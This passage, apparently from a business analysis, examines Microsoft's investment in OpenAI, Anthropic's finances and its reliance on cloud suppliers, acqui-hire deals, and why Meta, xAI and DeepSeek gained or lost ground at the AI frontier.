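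That month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion, about seven times the money invested. A footnote described a 20% annual increase from 2025, which would roughly double the figure in four years. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes him as saying that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk". He had reason to stress the risk, since Musk's lawyers were presenting the same figures as evidence of greed, but the doubts in the 2018 emails support his account.

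### What Microsoft gained and gave up

The licence let Microsoft offer AI products years before it could have relied on its own models. In 2021 GitHub, its service for programmers, previewed Copilot, an assistant that used an OpenAI model to suggest code. In February 2023 Microsoft added an OpenAI chatbot to Bing, its search engine, and it later sold a version of Copilot for Word, Excel and its other office programs. Bing stayed far behind Google, but the office programs already had hundreds of millions of paying users, who could get AI features without changing supplier. AI was a sustaining innovation for that business, so Microsoft had less reason than Google to hesitate.

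Hood was right about the cloud. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's own sales. It recorded another $10 billion in the next three months, about 11% of its $92.3 billion total revenue. That was more than it earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface computers, as Bishop (2026) reported from the company's filing in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

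These sales also expose Microsoft to OpenAI's finances. OpenAI's revenue in the same three months was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). It therefore owed Microsoft about as much as it took in from all its customers, and it can keep doing that only while investors cover its other costs. Where's Your Ed At, a blog critical of the AI industry, cites a Bloomberg estimate that OpenAI provided about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales in the year to June. The estimate assumes those sales kept growing at 123% a year, the last rate Microsoft had reported.

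Microsoft had given up direct control, which became a problem on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and its executives learned of the decision only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Over the weekend, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary, and Nadella publicly offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, which Microsoft estimated would cost about $25 billion. Nadella later said the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor.

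Altman returned after four days. In discussions with him about a new board, Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. Nadella testified that OpenAI could have ignored his views. Microsoft's veto did not cover the choice of a chief executive, so its influence that weekend came from being able to hire OpenAI's whole staff.

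### From exclusive partner to shareholder

Under an unusual term of the original agreement, Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted only until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can match people at most work, and OpenAI would decide when that had happened. The two companies rewrote their contract in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a more conventional company, and again in April 2026.

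| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power | Azure only until January 2025, then Microsoft had first refusal | OpenAI may buy elsewhere, but commits to $250 billion more of Azure | Microsoft remains the main provider |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers | On Azure only | On Azure only, until AGI | On any cloud, with new products on Azure first |
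| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive until AGI | Exclusive until AGI, and lasting to 2032 even if AGI comes sooner | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments from its revenue | Until AGI | Until a panel of experts confirms AGI | To 2030 whatever happens, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's financial interest | A capped share of profits | A stake of about 27%, without a cap | The same stake, later diluted |

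Microsoft (2025) valued its stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion when it announced the 2025 terms, which gave it the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Nadella told investors on an earnings call the next day that the company had "roughly 10Xed our investment".

OpenAI's largest gain in 2026 was the freedom to sell through Amazon and Google. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technical progress (Microsoft, 2026). As a large shareholder and creditor, Microsoft also benefits when OpenAI can sell to more customers. The Next Web overlooks these benefits when it argues that Microsoft would have given up exclusivity only if it no longer needed it.

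*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news article on the 2026 agreement, reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, though neither company has publicly confirmed the percentage. The Information reported that total payments are capped at $38 billion, which Reuters (2026) could not verify. If both figures are right, the payments will stop once OpenAI has earned $190 billion in revenue. That would take almost five years at the rate of summer 2026, but OpenAI's revenue had nearly tripled in a year, so the payments could end well before 2030.

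Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to about 25% by June 2026 and 24% by September, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). The filing contains no explanation, but the most likely reason is that OpenAI issued new shares to other investors and staff. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make a 24% stake worth about $300 billion, or 23 times what Microsoft invested and more than three times the projection in the 2023 memo. The real value could be much lower, because Microsoft could not sell a stake that size quickly and OpenAI has put off listing its shares until 2027.

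### Building its own models again

Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, to run a new AI division in March 2024, and in August 2025 the division showed the first large language model it had trained entirely by itself. The Next Web counts three in-house models that compete with OpenAI's. By July 2026 Microsoft planned to use a mix of its own and other companies' models, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). It had also invested in Anthropic and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on that stake in one quarter.

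This effort had not replaced OpenAI. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* reports that in summer 2026 a Microsoft executive told staff to use OpenAI's model by default in their own work. Microsoft had none of the leading models on Artificial Analysis' index that autumn, and it had already dropped off Stanford's list of the main builders of notable models in 2025. Nadella had wanted to outsource the development and keep the expertise, but Microsoft's own researchers had less computing power to maintain that expertise.

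### Is a stake in a startup as good as a separate unit?

OpenAI fitted Christensen's idea of a separate unit that can welcome small orders better than most corporate divisions could. The $100 million it was trying to earn in 2022 was about 0.05 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, too little to interest Microsoft's managers much. OpenAI could also release ChatGPT without asking Microsoft, whereas a Microsoft division would have needed permission from a company that remembered withdrawing its chatbot Tay.

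The arrangement still met some resistance inside Microsoft. OpenAI needed chips that Microsoft's own researchers also wanted, and it got them because Nadella and Scott overruled the doubters, including Gates. A startup with independent owners can escape a large firm's habits, but if it depends on that firm for scarce resources, the firm's leaders still have to choose it over the firm's own projects.

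Ownership is the larger difference. Teradyne kept all the sales and knowledge that its separate unit produced. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT are OpenAI's customers. OpenAI also competes with Microsoft's Copilot for business customers. The disk-drive maker Quantum also owned only part of a startup, Plus Development, but Plus was small enough for Quantum to absorb when Quantum's old business failed. In November 2023, Microsoft made a comparable plan to absorb OpenAI's staff, which would have cost $25 billion. At OpenAI's present valuation, even Microsoft could not easily buy the rest of the company.

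By late 2026 the investment had made Microsoft money and got AI into its products early. It had not given Microsoft the leading position in making models that Gates had wanted. The separate unit Christensen recommended is meant to secure both, though Google's experience with DeepMind suggests that owning a strong laboratory does not guarantee an early product.

Nadella's comparison with IBM therefore still partly holds. Microsoft's licence is now non-exclusive, as IBM's was, and OpenAI can sell the same models to Microsoft's competitors. But IBM owned no part of Microsoft. If OpenAI becomes the next Microsoft, Microsoft will own roughly a quarter of it, less any dilution from further share issues, and will have until 2032 to develop models that can replace OpenAI's.

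## Can AI startups lead while they depend on established firms for computing power and money?

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a leading AI startup that rents its computers from shareholders. Its best model topped Artificial Analysis' ranking in November 2026, and it rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all own part of it and sell competing models. David Teece, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in 1986 how this kind of dependence can leave an inventor with little of the profit from its own invention.

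### Who profits from an invention?

Teece asked why imitators and suppliers often earn more from a new product than the firm that introduced it. Who earns the most depends partly on how easily others can copy the invention, since a strong patent or a well-kept secret gives the inventor time. It also depends on who owns the complementary assets the product needs, such as factories, a sales force or a repair service.

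One of Teece's examples is the CT scanner, which builds a picture of the inside of the body from many X-rays. EMI, a British music and electronics company, invented it and began selling it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and quick repairs, which EMI was not set up to provide. General Electric already sold X-ray machines to the same hospitals. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight.

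A startup can rent the computers it lacks, but the price depends on how many firms own them. Suppose a startup's AI model could earn 100 a year, and the computers to run it cost their owner 40. If one firm owns the only suitable computers, it can charge almost 100 and leave the startup nearly nothing. If several firms own such computers and some are idle, competition will push the price down towards 40, and the startup will keep almost 60. The price rises if all the computers are busy, because the startup then has to outbid other customers.

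This helps to explain Oracle's success. IBM's papers made the relational database easy to copy, and Oracle needed only ordinary computers, which several manufacturers were eager to sell. Google published the transformer just as openly, but building a frontier model with it takes computing power on a scale that few firms own.

### A forecast for AI

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied Teece's reasoning to the companies that build large AI models. They think patents offer little protection, because much AI research may be too abstract to patent and the field moves faster than patent offices. Developers can still keep their training data, methods and finished models secret, and people learn some of the skill by doing. The paper compares this skill with early genetic engineering, which spread slowly because newcomers had to learn it from the pioneers. But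 Azoulay and his colleagues expect the knowledge to leak as engineers change jobs.

They think the complementary assets are harder to obtain, and they list six: computers for training, the capacity to run models for customers, safety procedures, quality tests, private training data, and the information a company gains from its own users. Computers are the clearest case. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, which would have cost about $10 billion at retail prices.

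Azoulay and colleagues therefore forecast a market in which a few firms control the main models and startups mostly build applications on top of them. According to MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace*, they compare this to smartphones, where Apple and Google control the operating systems and set the terms for app developers. Giving models away would not necessarily prevent this. Insulin's formulation patents expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope was a "rogue" giant such as Meta that shared its models for its own reasons, though they doubted it would do so for ever.

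Anthropic is a good test of both parts of the forecast. The market for the best models is concentrated, as predicted, with three companies holding the top places in late 2026. But two of the three were founded as startups, and neither owned the computers that are decisive under the forecast.

### What Anthropic earns and owes

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and had to publish detailed accounts beforehand. The table compares it with OpenAI, whose figures come from press reports.

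| Billions of dollars | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Operating result, April–June 2026 | +1.0 | −10.1 |
| Operating result, July–September 2026 | −0.6 | −10.9 |

Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Comparing its revenue with OpenAI's also overstates Anthropic's relative size. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic counts the full price of what cloud companies sell on its behalf, while in some channels OpenAI counts only its own share.

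According to the accounts, Anthropic's fees to its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so they were at least that much, or about a sixth of its $16.3 billion in revenue for those months. If the proportion was the same in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue after fees was at most about $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. It cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, or 48 cents for each dollar of revenue, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. In the third quarter, the company spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity it books years ahead. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to this spending and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, according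 to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without that charge and the cost of paying staff in shares, it made a profit of about 15% of revenue.

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure, to get cheaper capacity. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investors' note, puts the part due in the 12 months after September at $69.8 billion. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year. The company can therefore pay its bills only by growing further or drawing on its savings, although about $214 billion of the total is conditional or can be cancelled.

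Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. So far customers have paid for most of its computing. Investors' money has served mainly as security for contracts Anthropic could not otherwise have signed. OpenAI is in a weaker position because it loses more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue.

### Suppliers that are also owners and rivals

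Anthropic depends on its suppliers in several ways at once.

| Supplier | Anthropic's spending commitment | Supplier's other interests |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Owns 13.4%, sells Claude to its cloud customers, makes Gemini |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Owns 14.6%, sells Claude to its cloud customers, makes the Nova models |
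| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 | Owns Elon Musk's AI laboratory, xAI |
| Microsoft | $30 billion, announced in November 2025 | Owns shares, sells Claude to its cloud customers, owns about a quarter of OpenAI |

Anthropic has promised to pay Google and Amazon at least $231 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. That is four and a half times the roughly $51 billion that the two have invested in Anthropic, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offering price, their stakes were worth about $308 billion on paper. Amazon also holds loans that it can exchange for more shares, which would raise its stake from 14.6% to 23.6%.

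Anthropic's suppliers were still investing in the company at its IPO. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) lists seven chip and cloud companies that together agreed to buy $26 billion of shares, including $10 billion each for Google and Nvidia.

Supplying Anthropic with money and computing power does not give established firms a vote in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a separate class of shares without voting rights, held mainly by business partners. A company belonging to the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects most of the directors. Amazon cannot vote its shares, but they become ordinary voting shares if it sells them to an outsider.

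The cloud companies have more influence through sales. Their online marketplaces handled about 44% of Anthropic's sales between January and September 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. Anthropic warns investors that this lets the cloud companies see its prices and contract terms. It adds that suppliers might put their own need for compute, or that of "competitors in which they have invested", ahead of Anthropic's, and might use what they learn about Anthropic to improve their own products. It calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

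A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that the danger is near, because companies list even remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. But these warnings closely match what a regulator found in private documents nearly two years earlier.

### What the regulator found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to hand over information about their AI partnerships. A year later, its staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained shares in the startups or a portion of their revenue, and some had rights to be consulted or to limit whom their partner worked with. The startups had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

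The staff thought such deals could make it harder for other startups to get compute and skilled engineers, make it costly for the partners to switch cloud providers, and give the investors technical and business information that rivals lacked. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and two of the five commissioners endorsed only part of the report. As Anthropic prepared to list its shares, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when the inquiry began, said the investors' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

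Some of these concerns later proved more justified than others in Anthropic's case. Its spending commitments have grown enormously, and its suppliers see a good deal of its business. But it avoided being locked into one cloud. It spent years writing software that moves work among chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it now buys from at least four suppliers. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this gives it more room for error than smaller laboratories have.

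OpenAI was tied to Microsoft for longer. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2026 that the Azure contract had held the company back and that Anthropic had shown her how powerful it was to sell through several clouds. Exclusive terms like those the FTC's staff described therefore did limit OpenAI. It was strong enough to negotiate its way out of them, but a smaller startup might not have been.

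### Nvidia and the owners of the chips

Five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, own most of the world's AI computing power. Google designs many of its own chips, but most of the other four companies' chips come from Nvidia. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending was three times Anthropic's revenue. A startup could not have built up a comparable stock of chips from its own income.

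Nvidia has earned more from AI than any of the companies competing to develop it. It was already an established maker of graphics cards for video games in 2012, when researchers trained the AlexNet neural network on two of them. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and a profit of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua. Anthropic and OpenAI together had $27 billion of revenue in their latest quarter, less than half of Nvidia's profit.

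This fits Teece's argument. Nvidia owned a specialised asset that every developer needed and few other firms could supply, and it kept 56 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, even though it did not invent the transformer or the chatbot. Its biggest customers are established cloud companies, and the large sums they pay give Google and Amazon a strong reason to design their own chips. Anthropic uses both firms' chips, which helps it avoid depending on Nvidia alone.

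### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

Large firms have also taken over the people and technology of weaker startups without buying the companies. In a typical deal, the large firm pays to license the startup's technology, the startup passes much of the money to its investors, and its founders and best researchers go to work for the large firm. The startup continues as a smaller company under the same name. Most of the payment figures below are press estimates.

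| Date | Startup | Large firm | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Inflection, a chatbot maker | Microsoft | $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff |
| June 2024 | Adept, a maker of software agents | Amazon | $330 million | David Luan, the chief executive, and much of the team |
| August 2024 | Character.AI | Google | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and some researchers |
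| July 2025 | Windsurf, a coding tool | Google | $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, the chief executive, and some researchers |
| December 2025 | Groq, a chip designer | Nvidia | $20 billion | Jonathan Ross, the founder, and other senior staff |

Meta made a related deal with Scale AI in 2025, although it bought almost half of that company as well.

These arrangements may let the buyer avoid the competition review a full takeover would get, or at least hire the staff before a review ends. But Britain's competition regulator decided in September 2024 that it could review some such deals as mergers. It counted Microsoft's deal with Inflection as one because Microsoft had taken on a whole team and its know-how, but approved it because Inflection's chatbot had too few users to matter much to competition.

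The forecast by Azoulay and colleagues looks right for Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. All three trained their own large models and found the cost hard to sustain. Adept said that continuing would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money, and Character.AI turned to other developers' models after its founders left. Google paid heavily to rehire Shazeer, who had left because it would not release his chatbot, and made him one of the leaders of Gemini.

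OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed, reportedly because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would have covered Windsurf's too. Google made its own deal with Windsurf within hours. If so, Microsoft's contract affected which companies OpenAI could buy, without Microsoft having to do anything.

### Do the startups lead, or do their owners?

On one reading, the startups lead and the established firms are their suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI decide what to build and when to release it, and they make the models that customers choose. A cloud company could not use non-voting shares to force a merger or a change of strategy on Anthropic. The suppliers also compete with one another. If Google cut Anthropic off, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX would gain a very large customer, and Google would damage its own investment in Anthropic, worth about $147 billion.

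On the other reading, established firms lead through ownership. They rent computers to startups, take a fee on many of the sales and share in any rise in the startups' value. Anthropic spent about half of its second-quarter revenue on compute. Amazon and Google can also profit from a startup whose model beats their own, so the failure of Nova or Gemini would cost them less than losing the small-drive market cost Seagate.

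The ownership argument is strong on profit but weak on control, and even the share of profit is easy to exaggerate because founders, employees and other investors own most of Anthropic. Amazon and Google would together hold a little over a third even if Amazon exchanged all its loans for shares. Their income as suppliers is more secure, because Anthropic owes the minimum payments even if its shares become worthless. Those payments average about $27 billion a year for the next seven years.

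A severe chip shortage would test a supplier's control over a startup better than any contract does. Google would have to choose between running Gemini and delivering the capacity it had sold to Anthropic. Delivering in full while its own researchers went short would be good evidence that Google behaves as a supplier. The analyst quoted by Morningstar distinguishes capacity that Anthropic has under contract from capacity that is built and connected to power. Outsiders could track the gap between the two and see whether it is wider at suppliers with their own models.

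The share of revenue that Anthropic spends on compute would show whether it or its suppliers have the stronger bargaining position. If the share falls well below half as cheaper long-term contracts replace the short-term ones, Anthropic is keeping more of its revenue. If revenue keeps growing and the share stays where it is, the owners of the chips are taking a constant cut of the growth, as Teece would expect when such an asset is scarce. Price cuts would complicate the comparison. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so competition from OpenAI could raise the share even if suppliers charged no more.

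Anthropic is also trying to reduce its dependence on companies such as Google and Amazon through a project called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases data centres dedicated to its own use. Payments on the first leases come to $125.2 billion over five years. But its partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Google and Amazon are themselves among the largest potential sources of finance, at $20 billion and $15 billion, along with Broadcom, a chipmaker, at $42 billion.

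If Amazon or Google promoted its own model ahead of Claude on its cloud and customers switched, that would show they were loyal to the cloud company rather than to Claude. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think many would stay. In its mathematical model, a business that builds a product on one developer's AI learns how that AI behaves, which makes later improvements cheaper. The cost of reaching a given quality is divided by 1 + *k* × *use*, where *use* is how much the product was used earlier and *k* is the strength of the learning effect. If *k* is 0.5 and *use* is 1, the cost falls by a third, and a rival has to offer at least as large a saving to win the business over. Xu and colleagues assume this learning effect without measuring it, so the loyalty of Claude's customers is still unknown.

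OpenAI may be the hardest test, because it needs investors to cover an operating loss of more than $10 billion a quarter. If they stopped, it would have to shrink quickly or find a rich partner. Microsoft already has a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and once prepared to hire its whole staff, so the outcome could closely resemble Inflection's, on a far larger scale.

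## Do money and computing power decide who leads?

OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars a quarter on compute, which may help explain their lead, but Meta's experience suggests that a large supply of computing power doesn't guarantee the best model. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, bought about 224,000 of Nvidia's leading chips in 2024, more than Amazon or Google did, according to the research firm Omdia. In spring 2025 it released a disappointing model, and it took more than a year to recover.

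### Meta's rise and fall with Llama

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertisements between the posts and videos that people scroll through. A chatbot can replace a Google search but not a friend's holiday photographs, so Meta had much less reason than Google to fear for its existing business. It also had a respected laboratory, which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had started in 2013. The laboratory's free software for building neural networks, PyTorch, became the standard tool for AI researchers.

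Meta got its chips early, partly by luck. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a 2024 interview that Meta had ordered them in 2022 so it could recommend short videos and compete with TikTok. He doubled the order in case another use came along.

In February 2023 Meta published LLaMA, a family of language models. The 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on most tests because Meta had trained it on far more text for its size. Meta intended the models for researchers, but somebody leaked the files within days. That July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and let most businesses use it for free.

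Meta came closest to the lead with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model trails by counting the days between the release of its weights and the release of the first closed model that scored as well. By that measure, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Llama 4 followed in April 2025. Meta entered an experimental version, tuned for conversation, on the voting website Arena, where it came second. The version people could download came 32nd. Llama 4 also lacked the lengthy reasoning that OpenAI had shown nearly seven months earlier, and DeepSeek had published a method for it eleven weeks earlier. Meta had announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but postponed and never released it.

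### What went wrong at Meta

Giving the models away probably weakened Meta's incentive to be first. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that sharing the models cost Meta no revenue because it did not sell access to AI. He also wanted to avoid depending on a rival's closed system, the way Meta's apps depended on Apple's phones. A good free model was enough for that, even if it was not the best. OpenAI and Anthropic lose paying customers when their models fall behind, but Meta lost no sales when Llama fell behind. Arrow's reasoning applies in an unusual way here, since Meta had no existing profits to protect from AI but also expected no new profits from selling it.

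Meta also lost many of the people who had made Llama work, and its chips could not replace what they had learned by doing it. A research team based largely in Paris built the first version, and Meta then gave the work to a new product group. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that 11 of the 14 people credited on the original Llama paper had left, several of them for Mistral, a French startup.

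Research direction is a weaker explanation. LeCun had long argued that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, and he preferred systems that learn from video. But he had stopped managing the laboratory day to day in 2018 and did not run the Llama product team. After leaving Meta to start a company based on his own approach, he told the Financial Times that staff had "fudged" Llama 4's results a little by using different versions for different tests. He had a rival approach to promote, but the Arena episode supports his claim about the tests.

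Zuckerberg responded by spending heavily. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg personally recruited researchers from rivals, and Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that only a few senior people could expect such sums. In October it cut about 600 jobs from the new division but spared the unit that held its top recruits. Meta's capital spending rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025.

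The new division released its first model in April 2026, about nine months after it started, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. A July update focused on agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), a fourth version, Muse Spark 1.3, was third on Artificial Analysis' index by 2 September with 62 points, behind two Claude models, but only Meta's partners could use it.

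In October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. It had trained them in Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Wang called them "true frontier models" (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). Independent scores at first supported this claim. Muse Wonder Full scored 56, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two points below the leader (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*).

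Two weeks later Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in its index, and no Meta model ranked in the top six. Muse Wonder Full still led one of the nine tests, in the knowledge-work category. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reported in November that the ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44, compared with 58 for October's leader. The new index relies more on private questions and gives more weight to long scientific tasks. Either change could have lowered Meta's rank, so Meta may have been further behind in September than its third place suggested.

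Even so, Meta returned to the leading group in little more than a year, which few companies could have afforded. Its strategy also changed. Muse Wonder is closed, and Azoulay and colleagues had expected Meta to move to closed models eventually. Wang told Fried that Meta was still committed to open source, and it had recently released the weights of a different model, Muse Glimmer.

### xAI, a startup with an established firm's computers

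Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it soon had computing power on a scale that few startups could match. In 2024 it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, then doubled the number in about three months. In July 2025 its Grok 4 model topped Artificial Analysis' index.

xAI then fell behind without running short of chips. A later model, Grok 4.3, scored 38 on a version of the index where Claude Opus 5 reached 63. By February 2026 half of xAI's twelve founders had left, and Musk said the next month that he was rebuilding the company from its foundations. The rebuilding appears to have worked. Grok 4.5 scored 56 in July, and Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, level with OpenAI's best model and behind only Anthropic's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026).

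Grok 4.6 was also cheap to use. On long office tasks it needed about 53 steps on average, compared with 103 for Claude Opus 5, and it read a quarter as much text. Reviewers disagreed about how well it handled long tasks. Huxiu's *Grok 4.6上了牌桌，马斯克还差一部《奥德赛》* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says the model started long tasks well but often failed to finish them, and cites weak results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Artificial Analysis measured a score of 88.4% on one version of that test, in line with the leaders. But by the end of October, xAI was also missing from the top six on the revised index.

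xAI has been hard to classify as a startup or an established firm since February 2026, when Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. It is now a laboratory inside an older firm, as DeepMind is inside Google. But SpaceX makes its money from launches and satellite internet, which do not compete with AI for customers, so xAI's products did not threaten its existing sales.

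SpaceX owns a great deal of computing power but does not lead in AI. Its AI division invested $23.6 billion in the first half of 2026, more than four-fifths of SpaceX's capital spending, according to Huxiu. It invested another $16.4 billion in the third quarter, as EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reported. The third-quarter investment nearly equalled Anthropic's revenue for that quarter.

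The division's own revenue was $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier. Much of the growth came from renting out computers, including reported deals with Anthropic and Google, and from buying the coding tool Cursor, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). If chips alone produced the best models, SpaceX would have done better to keep its chips for Grok than to rent them to the company at the top of the ranking. Huxiu warns that if Grok drops out of the leading group, SpaceX will be left as a landlord of computing power. That business could be profitable, but it would make SpaceX a supplier in Teece's sense rather than a leader in AI.

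### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Chinese startups and established firms face the same restrictions, but the larger firms can afford many more of the chips that remain available.

DeepSeek was unusually well prepared for the US export controls on chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade shares, and the fund had collected about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began. Liang started DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money. He told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He also said that his researchers could use the chips without asking permission, and that management added more once an idea looked promising. Google Brain's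 computing credits gave researchers similar freedom, but they made it hard to concentrate chips on one large model.

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. Training took about 57 days, or 2.79 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours on faster chips to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 matched or beat on most tests.

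Much of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. The model contains many small sub-networks, and a built-in router chooses a few of them to process each word. V3 used only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word, while Llama 3.1 used all 405 billion of its own. DeepSeek's engineers also wrote low-level code that set aside part of each chip to manage communication, which partly made up for the H800's slower connections.

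DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on V3. A week after R1 came out, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

The $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, and DeepSeek reported that it excluded earlier research and failed experiments. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The two figures are compatible, because a laboratory can own $1.6 billion of equipment and use only a few million dollars' worth of computing time for its final run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that his company had trained a comparable model for a few tens of millions of dollars, and that V3 was roughly in line with the expected fall in costs. Amodei was a competitor and wanted stricter chip controls, so he had reasons to play V3 down. DeepSeek showed that good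 engineering could replace perhaps nine-tenths of the compute in one training run, but not that a laboratory could do without a large stock of chips.

DeepSeek did not keep its position. Baidu added R1 to its search engine within weeks, so Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) go too far when they say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. But they are right that later Chinese models have been much more useful for coding. In October 2026 the best DeepSeek model with public weights scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader.

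### Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu

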